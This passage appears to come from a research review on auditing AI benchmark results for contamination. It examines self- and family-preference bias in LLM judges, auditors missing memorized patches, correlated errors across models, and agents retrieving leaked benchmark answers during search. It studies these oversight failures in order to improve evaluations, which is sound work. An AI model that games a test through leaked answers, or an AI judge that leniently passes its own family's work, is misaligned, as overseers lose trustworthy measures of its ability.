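When a single agent had done the research, Anthropic marked the newly found answers as wrong without rerunning the questions. For the multi-agent version, it blocked the leaked sources and reran the 11 flagged questions, and Opus 4.6 still answered eight correctly. Sonnet 4.6 answered five of its 11 correctly, according to its model card. Together, the two models answered 13 of 22 correctly, so marking every flagged answer as wrong is probably too harsh here too.

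Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a miss rate for this kind of audit in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They tested web research agents, mainly Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, on medical questions. Their judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the retrieved text and decided whether it gave direct evidence for the correct answer. On one set of questions, the judge raised no false alarms and caught 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified, which implies that it missed one in six. That figure seems to come from only about a dozen leaks. On a larger set, people checked only the flagged cases and agreed with 94.85% of them. The judge and the main subject model came from different developers, so the study does not show how well a judge from the same family would have done.

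The same study suggests a gap in Anthropic's review, which looked for sources specific to Humanity's Last Exam. Wang and colleagues point out that answers also appear on forums, educational sites and question banks that may never mention the benchmark. The agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of MedMCQA, an older collection of medical exam questions.

Logs are even less useful for answers that a model remembers. Anthropic suspected that leaked BrowseComp answers had got into Mythos Preview's training data, so it asked the model the questions without letting it search or think first. The model answered 24.0% correctly. Some of its replies were long and contained deduction, so Anthropic also looked separately at replies of up to 5,000 tokens, of which 15.1% were correct. Anthropic considers this a better upper bound on memorization. The bound isn't firm, because a model that can't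 recall an answer immediately might still recognize it partway through a search.

### What each method can detect

The table below compares the methods on a coding task with a published fix.

| What happened | Comparing patches | Questioning the model | Reading the log | Blocking sources and rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model copied a memorized fix | Usually detectable, unless the fix is short | Detectable if the model recites the fix | Seldom detectable | Not detectable |
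| The model reworded a memorized fix | Seldom detectable | Detectable if the model recites the fix | Seldom detectable | Not detectable |
| The model downloaded the fix | Detectable if copied closely, but looks like memorization | Not detectable | Usually detectable | Detectable as a lower score |
| The model could have solved the task alone | Not detectable | Not detectable | Sometimes, if it had already built a working fix | Detectable for downloaded fixes |

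The methods also differ in how much they depend on the auditor's memory. Memory of the gold patch can distort a patch comparison, but a download is visible in the log whatever the auditor remembers. Log review by a sibling is therefore less affected by shared training data than patch comparison, although a lenient reviewer could still judge the download acceptable.

When a model has memorized an answer, the only evidence in its log may be a passing remark in its reasoning, like GPT-5.2's about `edit_only`. The model could have written the same code without that remark, so a reviewer's failure to find anything suspicious is very weak evidence against memorization.

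Finding out whether a model needed the answer to solve the task is harder still. When a model retrieves an answer, an evaluator can remove the source and run the task again, as Jain did, but a developer cannot easily remove a memorized patch from a trained model. Even a perfect record of which fixes Mythos Preview had memorized would not show how many of those tasks it could have solved without them.

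## Evidence that judges favor models of their own family

If judges are lenient toward models of their own family, audits like Anthropic's will miss some of the answers they are meant to flag. Most research on this kind of bias studies a different task, rating the quality of answers, and more of it tests whether judges favor their own answers than whether they favor answers from their family.

### Separating bias from quality

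A judge that rates its sibling's answers above a competitor's may simply be right. Comparing the judge's scores with human scores does not settle the matter, because some judges are more generous than people to every model. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) separate these explanations in *Play Favorites* with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. Without its subscripts, the equation is:

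```
judge's score = α + δ + β × S + γ × own + λ × sibling + η + ε
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The quality of the answer according to an independent reference, such as human raters |
| β | How closely the judge's scores follow the reference scores |
| α, δ | A starting level common to all judges, and this judge's general strictness or generosity |
| γ × own | Self-preference: "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise |
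| λ × sibling | Family preference: "sibling" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote the answer and 0 otherwise |
| η | An adjustment for the quality being rated, such as conciseness or correctness |
| ε | The remaining error |

The paper illustrates the equation with a simulated judge whose β is 0.8 and whose γ is 0.25, with the other terms left out. If the judge's answer and a competitor's both have a quality of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the competitor's 0.40. If the judge's answer has a quality of only 0.2, it gets 0.41, which is so close to the competitor's score that it hides the bias. If the judge's answer has a quality of 0.8, it gets 0.89, and the gap between the scores is 0.49, almost twice the bias.

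The estimates depend on the human ratings used as the reference. If the raters overlook a real difference in quality, the regression may count it as family preference. It will do the same if the judge and its siblings share a preference that people do not, such as one for longer answers.

### Family preference in quality ratings

In the main experiment, nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, most of them questions and the rest requests to summarize news articles. The same models then judged the answers. Three trained people also rated every answer on six qualities, including completeness and logical correctness, and their average rating served as the reference.

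The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. Claude and GPT judges also favored models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored both older Claude models higher than the reference justified.

These effects were small, comparable to a difference of 0.02 when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But with scores this close, 0.02 can change the models' ranking. A more serious concern is that the human raters' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with ratings from judges in other families as the reference, and the Claude and GPT judges still favored models from their own families.

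Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied family preference in *Who Judges Matters* with four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers.

The researchers compared the judges on the same answers, checking whether Qwen's answers got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would mix bias with answer quality, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. By that measure, Qwen looks heavily biased, with a gap of 16 percentage points, and Yi looks neutral. The table gives the share of support each family's answers received, counting a split decision as half.

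| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift, and the average over the four families is 6.7 points. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis barely changed the estimate, although the two people whose labels the team used agreed on only two thirds of the items.

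Differences in the judges' skill could explain part of these lifts. A judge that often guesses gives every family about 50%, so it overrates a weak family whether or not the two are related. The Yi judge's 49.7% for Yi fits this pattern. The Qwen judge was the most consistent of the four when the order of the answers changed, and a more consistent judge would give more support to the strongest family. Gemma's result is harder to explain this way, because guessing could move its support from 45.9% toward 50% but not past it to 54.3%.

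The size of the effect also depends on the analysis. Across 72 combinations of settings, the average lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the average lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points. The study did not test code, mathematics or the closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI use as auditors. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did test older closed models, so the two studies together make it likely that Claude and GPT judges favor their own families when judging prose, but they are weaker evidence about judges of code.

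It can also be hard to decide which models belong to the same family. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) examines what happens when a judge overlaps with the source of the synthetic data used to train the model it judges. For example, a Claude judge might favor the *SWE-smith* agent because that agent learned mostly from Claude's output.

### Self-preference when the right answer is known

Favoritism is easier to measure in mathematics and code, because a program can check which answers are correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks.

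Models that solved more problems were also better judges, and most of their self-preference was justified. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer to the correct one 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. On code, the larger models did so roughly 50% to 75% of the time.

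For tasks without a checkable answer, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used "gold judgments", the combined verdicts of three models from other families. It took the win rate a judge gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate those answers got from the gold judgments. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points, and the 14B version by 2.1. People agreed with the gold judgments 74% of the time on 100 comparisons, so a difference as small as 2.1 points means little.

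Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that more capable judges were often no less biased toward their own answers than other judges, and sometimes more so. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 models, then looked only at pairs with nearly equal scores, where a fair judge would have little reason to prefer its own.

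These findings conflict less than they seem to. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so it has fewer chances to prefer a wrong answer of its own. Its average bias can be lower even if, when it is wrong, it chooses its own answer more often than a weaker model does.

### The objection that judges are uncertain, not biased

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of this evidence has a simpler explanation. Researchers look for harmful self-preference on items that the judge got wrong. Those items are hard for the judge, so it may not be able to tell which answer is right. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time, and a study that counts those choices as self-preference will report a large bias.

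The researchers control for judges that simply find a problem difficult. When a judge answers a math problem incorrectly and then prefers its answer to a correct one, they replace its answer with another model's wrong answer and ask again. If the judge is equally likely to choose the other model's wrong answer, it has trouble with the problem but doesn't favor itself. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference.

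The team applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues, with 16 judges and more than 37,000 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some examples show how much the outcome varies:

| Judge | Task | How strongly it preferred its own wrong answer | What remained after the control, in points |
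|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Code | 22.9% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Code | 25.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

This is a strong objection, and it means that most earlier figures for harmful self-preference can't be taken at face value. For example, the 86% for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics combines bias with inability to see the mistake. But a sizable effect remains after the control in several of the largest judges, which are the closest in the study to the models that labs use as auditors. Those estimates are also the least certain because strong models make few mistakes. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics is based on 20 problems.

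The study tested self-preference, so its 89.6% figure does not apply to family preference. Awuni and colleagues had already compared different judges on the same answers, which controls for the quality of the answers but not for how well each judge can assess them. A similar control for family preference would replace the sibling's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from an unrelated model.

A judge may pass an answer it should have rejected because it is biased or because it cannot detect the problem. Either way, people relying on the audit get the same wrong verdict. The cause matters more when a developer chooses a remedy, because telling a judge to be impartial will not help if it cannot detect the problem.

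### Leniency in verdicts of "unacceptable"

An auditor decides whether something is wrong with an answer, not which of two answers is better. The closest evidence on such verdicts comes from *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 prompts about risks to children. Some prompts ask for help deceiving a minor, and others come from a child who depends too heavily on a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 score the responses for risk, and responses that score above a threshold count as unacceptable.

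The three judges also wrote some of the responses. To test for leniency toward their own families, the researchers fitted a regression to 7,489 individual verdicts. It controlled for differences in judges' strictness and in the quality of each model's responses, and included a term for cases where the judge and the response came from the same family. That term's coefficient was −0.350 (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹), so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

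The coefficient is on a logarithmic scale and means the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower in same-family cases. That would reduce a 50% chance of the verdict to about 41%. The difference did not change the ranking of the models much, because their failure rates were far apart. GPT-5.4 failed on 58% of the prompts and Opus 4.6 on 7%.

Despite the label, the result appears to concern only self-preference. The regression covered responses from five models, which with 500 prompts and three judges makes 7,500 verdicts, almost exactly the number analyzed. The only related model each judge evaluated was therefore itself, so the 30% is not good evidence of how a Claude judge treats a different Claude model.

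Roytburg and colleagues' objection applies here too. Suppose Opus 4.6 fails to detect the danger in a prompt. It will probably write an unacceptable response, and later, as a judge, it may accept any model's unacceptable response to that prompt. Since its own failures cluster on such prompts, it will seem lenient toward itself. The regression adjusts for each model's average performance but not for which prompts it failed on, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

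### Why a judge might favor its family

One proposed cause is self-recognition. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models better at identifying their own summaries of news articles also preferred them more. When Roytburg and colleagues reran that experiment with their control, the preference disappeared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points more likely to choose other models' inferior summaries than their own.

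The weakness of that rerun is that GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 favors models in its own family, it would mark a GPT-4 summary as inferior only when it was clearly bad. The GPT-4 summaries in the test would then be worse than the ones they were matched with, and GPT-4 could reject them for their quality. The result weakens the case for self-recognition but doesn't refute it.

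The other main explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to a judge. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) examined eight judges in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* and found significant self-preference in GPT-4. The judges had no information about who wrote each text, and the researchers suggest that the judges favored text they would have been likely to generate themselves.

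Familiarity would also explain family preference, since models in the same family are trained on similar data and tend to write alike. Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity by the probability that judges assigned to the tokens in each answer. This was typically about 50% for answers from the judge's own family, compared with 25% for answers from other families. When they added this measure to their analysis, the same-family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant.

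This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference. Training might make a judge both assign certain answers high probability and score them highly, without the first causing the second. Testing for causation would require changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same, which the study did not attempt.

Chen, Wang and colleagues came closer to an experiment by training a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations. As judges, the two models overrated their own answers against each other's by 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the developers' own chat versions, which had different training. Shared training may have made the judges fairer. It may instead have made the two models' answers so similar that each judge favored both, a family preference that comparing them only with each other would not reveal. The experiment included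 no third model that could have distinguished these possibilities.

### Mixed panels

The simplest remedy is to add judges from other families, which reduces the bias in proportion to their share of the panel. If each related judge adds 6.7 points to a model's support and unrelated judges add nothing, the average rises by about 1.7 points when one judge in four is related and by about 4.5 when two in three are.

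Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across all four families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates. The result (which candidate won, or a tie) differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Any change of judges alters some close decisions, so family preference doesn't account for all of that difference. Removing one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results.

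A panel with judges from several families can also depend mostly on one judge. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a weight of 70% in their panel, GPT-5.4 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5%. They chose the weights that best matched human verdicts, which is reasonable, but the result is close to a single judge. When they recalculated the results without Opus 4.6 as a judge, Opus 4.6 still had one of the lower failure rates.

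An auditor concerned about leniency could flag an answer if any judge objects, rather than averaging the judgments. This rule protects against a lenient judge but produces more false alarms. In CAREBench, it agreed with human verdicts 73.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for a majority vote.

### Hidden authorship and statistical correction

Leaving the author's name off an answer does little to reduce self-preference if the cause is familiarity. The judges in most of these studies did not know who had written what. Hiding the style works somewhat better. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same humorous or engaging style before the judges saw them. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B.

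Memorization audits cannot fully use this remedy because rewriting a patch would destroy the exact wording that shows copying. A developer could standardize the spacing and line breaks in every patch, but those probably reveal little about the author.

A developer can instead estimate the bias and subtract it. In the equation above, this means subtracting γ from the judge's scores for its own answers and λ from its scores for its siblings' answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend this method when a sample of independent ratings is available. But they also found that the bias varied with the quality being rated. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, favored themselves more on logical correctness than on most other qualities. The bias also varied with the kind of task, so a correction estimated on summaries may be wrong for code.

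Subtraction also corrects only the average. If a judge misses too many memorized patches, a correction can raise the estimated total without identifying the patches the judge missed. Anthropic's method removes particular problems from the benchmark, so it needs a correct verdict on each problem.

Changing the judge's instructions takes even less effort. Yang and colleagues asked judges to compare answers on separate qualities before choosing one, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. But when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for uncertainty, reasoning first had inconsistent effects, and some Qwen judges became more biased.

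### How Anthropic graded the olympiad proofs

Anthropic combined several of these remedies when it tested Mythos Preview on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems that require written proofs. The competition took place after the model's training data ended, so memorization of the official solutions was not a concern. Anthropic followed a grading procedure from MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions. Gemini 3.1 Pro first rewrote each proof. Then Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself each graded the rewritten version, and the lowest grade counted.

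Mythos Preview scored 97.6% over ten attempts at each problem. Anthropic disclosed that its own two judges might be biased. To offset this, it pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had found no fault with 58 of the 60 proofs.

The lowest-grade rule is the best feature of this design. Two of the three judges are Claude models, from the same family as the model being graded, and the third is Gemini. If Gemini gives a proof four points out of seven, the Claude judges can lower the final grade but cannot raise it above four. With an average or a majority vote, their leniency could have raised the score.

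The result still depends on Gemini detecting mistakes. If all three judges miss the same gap in a proof, the rule does not help. The rewriting may also introduce a bias, because it puts every proof into the words of one of the judges. If judges give familiar text higher scores, Gemini might score its own rewrites too high. That would apply to every model's proofs, so it would affect the scores more than the comparison between models.

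Anthropic also checked its procedure against MathArena's published results. It scored Opus 4.6 at 42.3%, compared with MathArena's 47.0%. This suggests that Anthropic's grading was not unusually generous to a Claude model, although one comparison on six problems is limited evidence.

The SWE-bench screen had no comparable safeguard, as Anthropic describes no judge from another company. The equivalent of taking the lowest grade would be to take the highest memorization score from several auditors, including at least one from another company. A lenient Claude auditor then couldn't clear a patch alone, though the screen would probably produce more false positives.

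### From quality ratings to memorization verdicts

None of these studies had a judge assess whether an answer was memorized. A judge can overrate code from a model in its own family and still detect that it is identical to the gold patch. An auditor also has firmer evidence than a judge of essays or chatbot replies, because it can compare the answer with a written reference.

Family preference may bias the auditor less on memorized patches, which matter most to the audit. The preference seems to depend at least partly on how sibling models write. A patch that a Claude model wrote independently will probably resemble what a Claude auditor would write, but a memorized patch reproduces a human programmer's code and comments. Familiarity with the sibling's style might therefore make the auditor less likely to wrongly flag original code without making it miss more copied code. This reasoning fails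 if the auditor has also memorized the gold patch, because the human's code is then familiar too.

The bias could enter when the auditor discounts overlap that any competent solver would produce. A model may consider a choice natural only because it would have made the same one. Discounting overlap is therefore closer to rating quality than to comparing texts. It matters most for patches with moderate overlap, where the auditor has no copied comment to rely on.

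As a rough estimate, suppose an impartial auditor would flag 80% of memorized patches, and a sibling model's odds of flagging each one were 30% lower, as in CAREBench. The sibling would flag about 74%, raising the miss rate from 20% to 26%. That difference is worth knowing about but would not ruin an audit. Both inputs are guesses, because CAREBench measured self-preference on a very different task and Anthropic did not publish its auditor's miss rate.

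Leniency toward the whole family would also affect all three models in Anthropic's comparison. It would leave more memorized answers in the benchmark, which would most help the model that had memorized the most. Self-preference could help a particular model, but we can't tell which one because Anthropic has not disclosed which model did the auditing. Measuring either effect would require patches known to be memorized or original, each judged by both a model from the family and one from outside it.

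## How shared training data can hide memorization from the auditor

Even an auditor that doesn't favor its own family can fail to flag a memorized patch. If it was trained on the same fix, the fix may look to it like what any competent programmer would write, so the match won't seem suspicious.

### The blind spot in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a sense of the possible damage. Take the invented patch that reuses the gold patch's `n-` prefix and seven-character checksum but has no copied comment. The auditor needs three numbers, which are also invented:

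- Before reading the patch, the auditor puts the chance that the model memorized the fix at 0.2.
- A model that had memorized the fix would write a patch with these features 90% of the time.
- An independent solver would write one 2% of the time.

```
0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.18 / 0.196 ≈ 0.92
```

A score of 0.92 is well above a threshold of 0.7, so the problem leaves the benchmark. Now suppose the auditor saw this fix many times in training and believes that 40% of independent solvers would write it:

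```
0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.40) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36
```

The problem stays in the benchmark. A smaller mistake would also have kept it there, since any estimate above about 10% brings the score below 0.7. The auditor's only mistake was about what a competent solver would do. It compared the patches correctly and followed the instruction to discount overlap that any such solver would produce.

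A copied comment is harder to mistake for independent work. Even an auditor that has memorized the line about old feed readers would be very unlikely to estimate that one programmer in ten would come up with it. So the blind spot, like family preference, matters most when the patch has no copied comment.

Recognizing the fix from training could also help the auditor, because it would have reason to suspect that its sibling saw the fix too and could start from a higher probability. If it starts from 0.6 instead of 0.2, the same mistaken estimate of 40% gives a score of 0.77, and the auditor flags the patch. But the auditor would have to distinguish code it remembers from code that seems familiar because it is obvious.

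### Indirect evidence for the blind spot

So far this is an argument and not a measured effect. The nearest experiments concern related tasks.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorization of a text as the difference between a model's expected performance on it when the training data include the text and when they don't. An auditor has only the performance with the text included, and has to estimate the performance without it.

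Researchers who study membership inference, which asks whether a model trained on a particular text, often compare the target model with a reference model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that text is simply easy to predict if both models assign it high probability, but that high probability from the target model alone suggests memorization. If the reference model also trained on the text, as a sibling auditor may have, the method will mistake memorized text for easy text.

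Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much the reference matters. They reran a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Then they tried to tell the inserted documents from their partners. The score below is the chance of ranking an inserted document above one left out, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

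| Reference model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.519 |
| The model as it was before this training stage | 0.603 |
| A model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 |
| The same training run without the inserted documents | 0.767 |

The best reference is therefore a closely related model that has not seen the text. A sibling auditor is closely related, but it has probably seen the gold patch. The experiment used token probabilities rather than a judge's written verdicts, so it supports this reasoning but doesn't show how large the effect is in an audit.

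Telling an auditor to set aside what it knows may only partly work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to forecast the outcomes of 477 questions using only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the models' performance on events covered by their training data and their performance on later events.

Harder questions don't seem to explain the rest of the gap. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September 2024. On events that neither had seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Models trained to reason at length left the larger gap, although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no forbidden facts. An auditor's explanation could likewise contain no memorized facts even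 if memory influenced its score. The parallel is imperfect because the forecasters gave their own answers, while an auditor estimates what somebody else would write.

Hindsight could also explain why an auditor misses memorization, even without shared training data. The auditor has the gold patch in its prompt, so any auditor, including a human or an unrelated model, may find the answer obvious after reading it. If hindsight is the main cause, using a different auditor would help little. A developer could ask the auditor to write several fixes of its own before showing it the gold patch. That should reduce hindsight, but an auditor that had memorized the gold patch might reproduce it.

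### When two auditors miss the same patch

A developer can add a second auditor and remove a problem if either one flags it. If each auditor misses 20% of memorized patches and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for errors that are not independent:

```
both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))
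```

p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If each auditor misses 20% of the patches and the correlation is 0.5, the share missed by both is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. The second auditor then catches 40% of the patches the first one missed, compared with 80% if their errors were independent.

That 40% is realistic for at least one other task. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Disagreement from the second model exposed 39% to 43% of the more accurate model's errors.

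### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one. Random choices would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so some agreement above chance is expected, but the variation between pairs is informative. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. On the smaller one, accuracy mattered more, and a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5 points.

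Models from different developers can still make the same errors. One Google model and one model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity called CAPA. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce, and divides by the most that could remain:

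```
CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison paired only models from different developers.

Goel and colleagues also had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. After controlling for the models' true accuracy, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This resembles the auditor's problem, because a judge that shares a model's misconception may mark the wrong answer as correct. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and acknowledge that they did not establish causation.

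Larger panels have the same overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. A judge was wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, who were themselves divided on some items.

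Even very high correlations between models' errors may not come from shared training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and lists overlapping training data as a possible cause. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which can itself make the errors correlate. For example, three forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any data.

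Results for code support the same conclusion. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and let groups of three or five programs vote. Voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs.

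In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 agent-written programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote of three.

That experiment repeated one from 1986, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found correlated failures among programs written by 27 human programmers. Ron and colleagues traced many of the agents' shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Correlated errors therefore don't prove shared training data. Two auditors may miss the same patch because both remember the fix, or because the patch is too short to give any auditor much evidence.

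### Whether an auditor from another company would help

If shared data within a family were the main cause of correlated errors, errors should be much less correlated across families. The evidence is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared models that answer questions about images. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two responses, using three Gemini models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

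| Study | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first way of reading verdicts | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second way | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strongest models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Even a real drop in correlation may be of little use. Gorbett and colleagues measured the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted. Switching from same-family to cross-family pairs lowered that share from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the verdicts, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether both models come from the same family.

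Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a frontier judge and those of a small open-weight judge. This is partly because judges with very different error rates cannot have perfectly correlated errors. But with these judges' average error rates of about 11% and 34%, the correlation could still have been as high as 0.49.

The next table applies these correlations to an audit with invented miss rates, in which the first auditor, a frontier model, misses 20% of memorized patches.

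| Second auditor | Its miss rate | Correlation | Patches both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with unrelated errors | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| A strong sibling | 20% | 0.40 | 10.4% |
| A strong rival | 20% | 0.42 | 10.7% |
| A weaker open model | 35% | 0.07 | 8.3% |

On these numbers the weaker model is the best available partner, although it would probably raise more false alarms. The calculation also assumes that correlations from rating responses carry over to memorization, which nobody has checked.

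An auditor from a rival developer may share the blind spot, because both developers may have trained on the same public code. OpenAI's probe drew details of benchmark tasks from models by three developers. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models only an issue's text and the project's name, and asked which file needed the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models were right 60% to 73% of the time and OpenAI models 62% to 76%. On two popular projects outside SWE-bench, Claude models were right 43% to 53% of the time and OpenAI models 38% to 52%. Knowing which file to change is much less than knowing the fix, and some projects may be easier to guess. But the drop is similar for both companies' models, which is consistent with both having trained on the same repositories.

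### The case for a sibling as the better auditor

An auditor has to predict what the subject model would write unaided, and a model from the same family may do this best. Suppose Claude models habitually split input checks into small helper functions, and the gold patch does the same. A Claude auditor would predict this similarity, while an auditor from outside the family might treat it as a sign of copying.

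*Looking Inward* (2024) supports a version of this idea. The researchers trained a Llama model and GPT-4o to predict the Llama model's behavior, and the Llama model was more accurate. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no advantage for a model judging itself, but found that similar models, such as two that differ only in their random starting values, track each other's word probabilities better. That result supports using siblings more directly, because it depends on similarity rather than on being the same model.

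Newer evidence suggests that training can make up for an outside model's disadvantage. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on data about their own and each other's behavior. Each model then predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. A model trained on enough code from another family might therefore also learn that family's habits.

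All of these experiments tested predictions of what a model actually does. A memorization auditor needs to predict what the model would have done if it had not seen the fix in training, which is different when the patch is memorized. An auditor that predicts its sibling very well would expect the memorized code and might conclude that such a model would write it naturally. The advantage of using a sibling as the auditor is therefore most credible for fixes that the auditor has not seen.

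Like the best reference models in the OLMo experiment, an older sibling whose training data end before the fix became public would have been trained on similar data but not on the text being tested for memorization. This could work for recent benchmarks, but not for much of SWE-bench Verified, because many of its issues are older than any model that could have been used this way.

### Errors that exaggerate memorization

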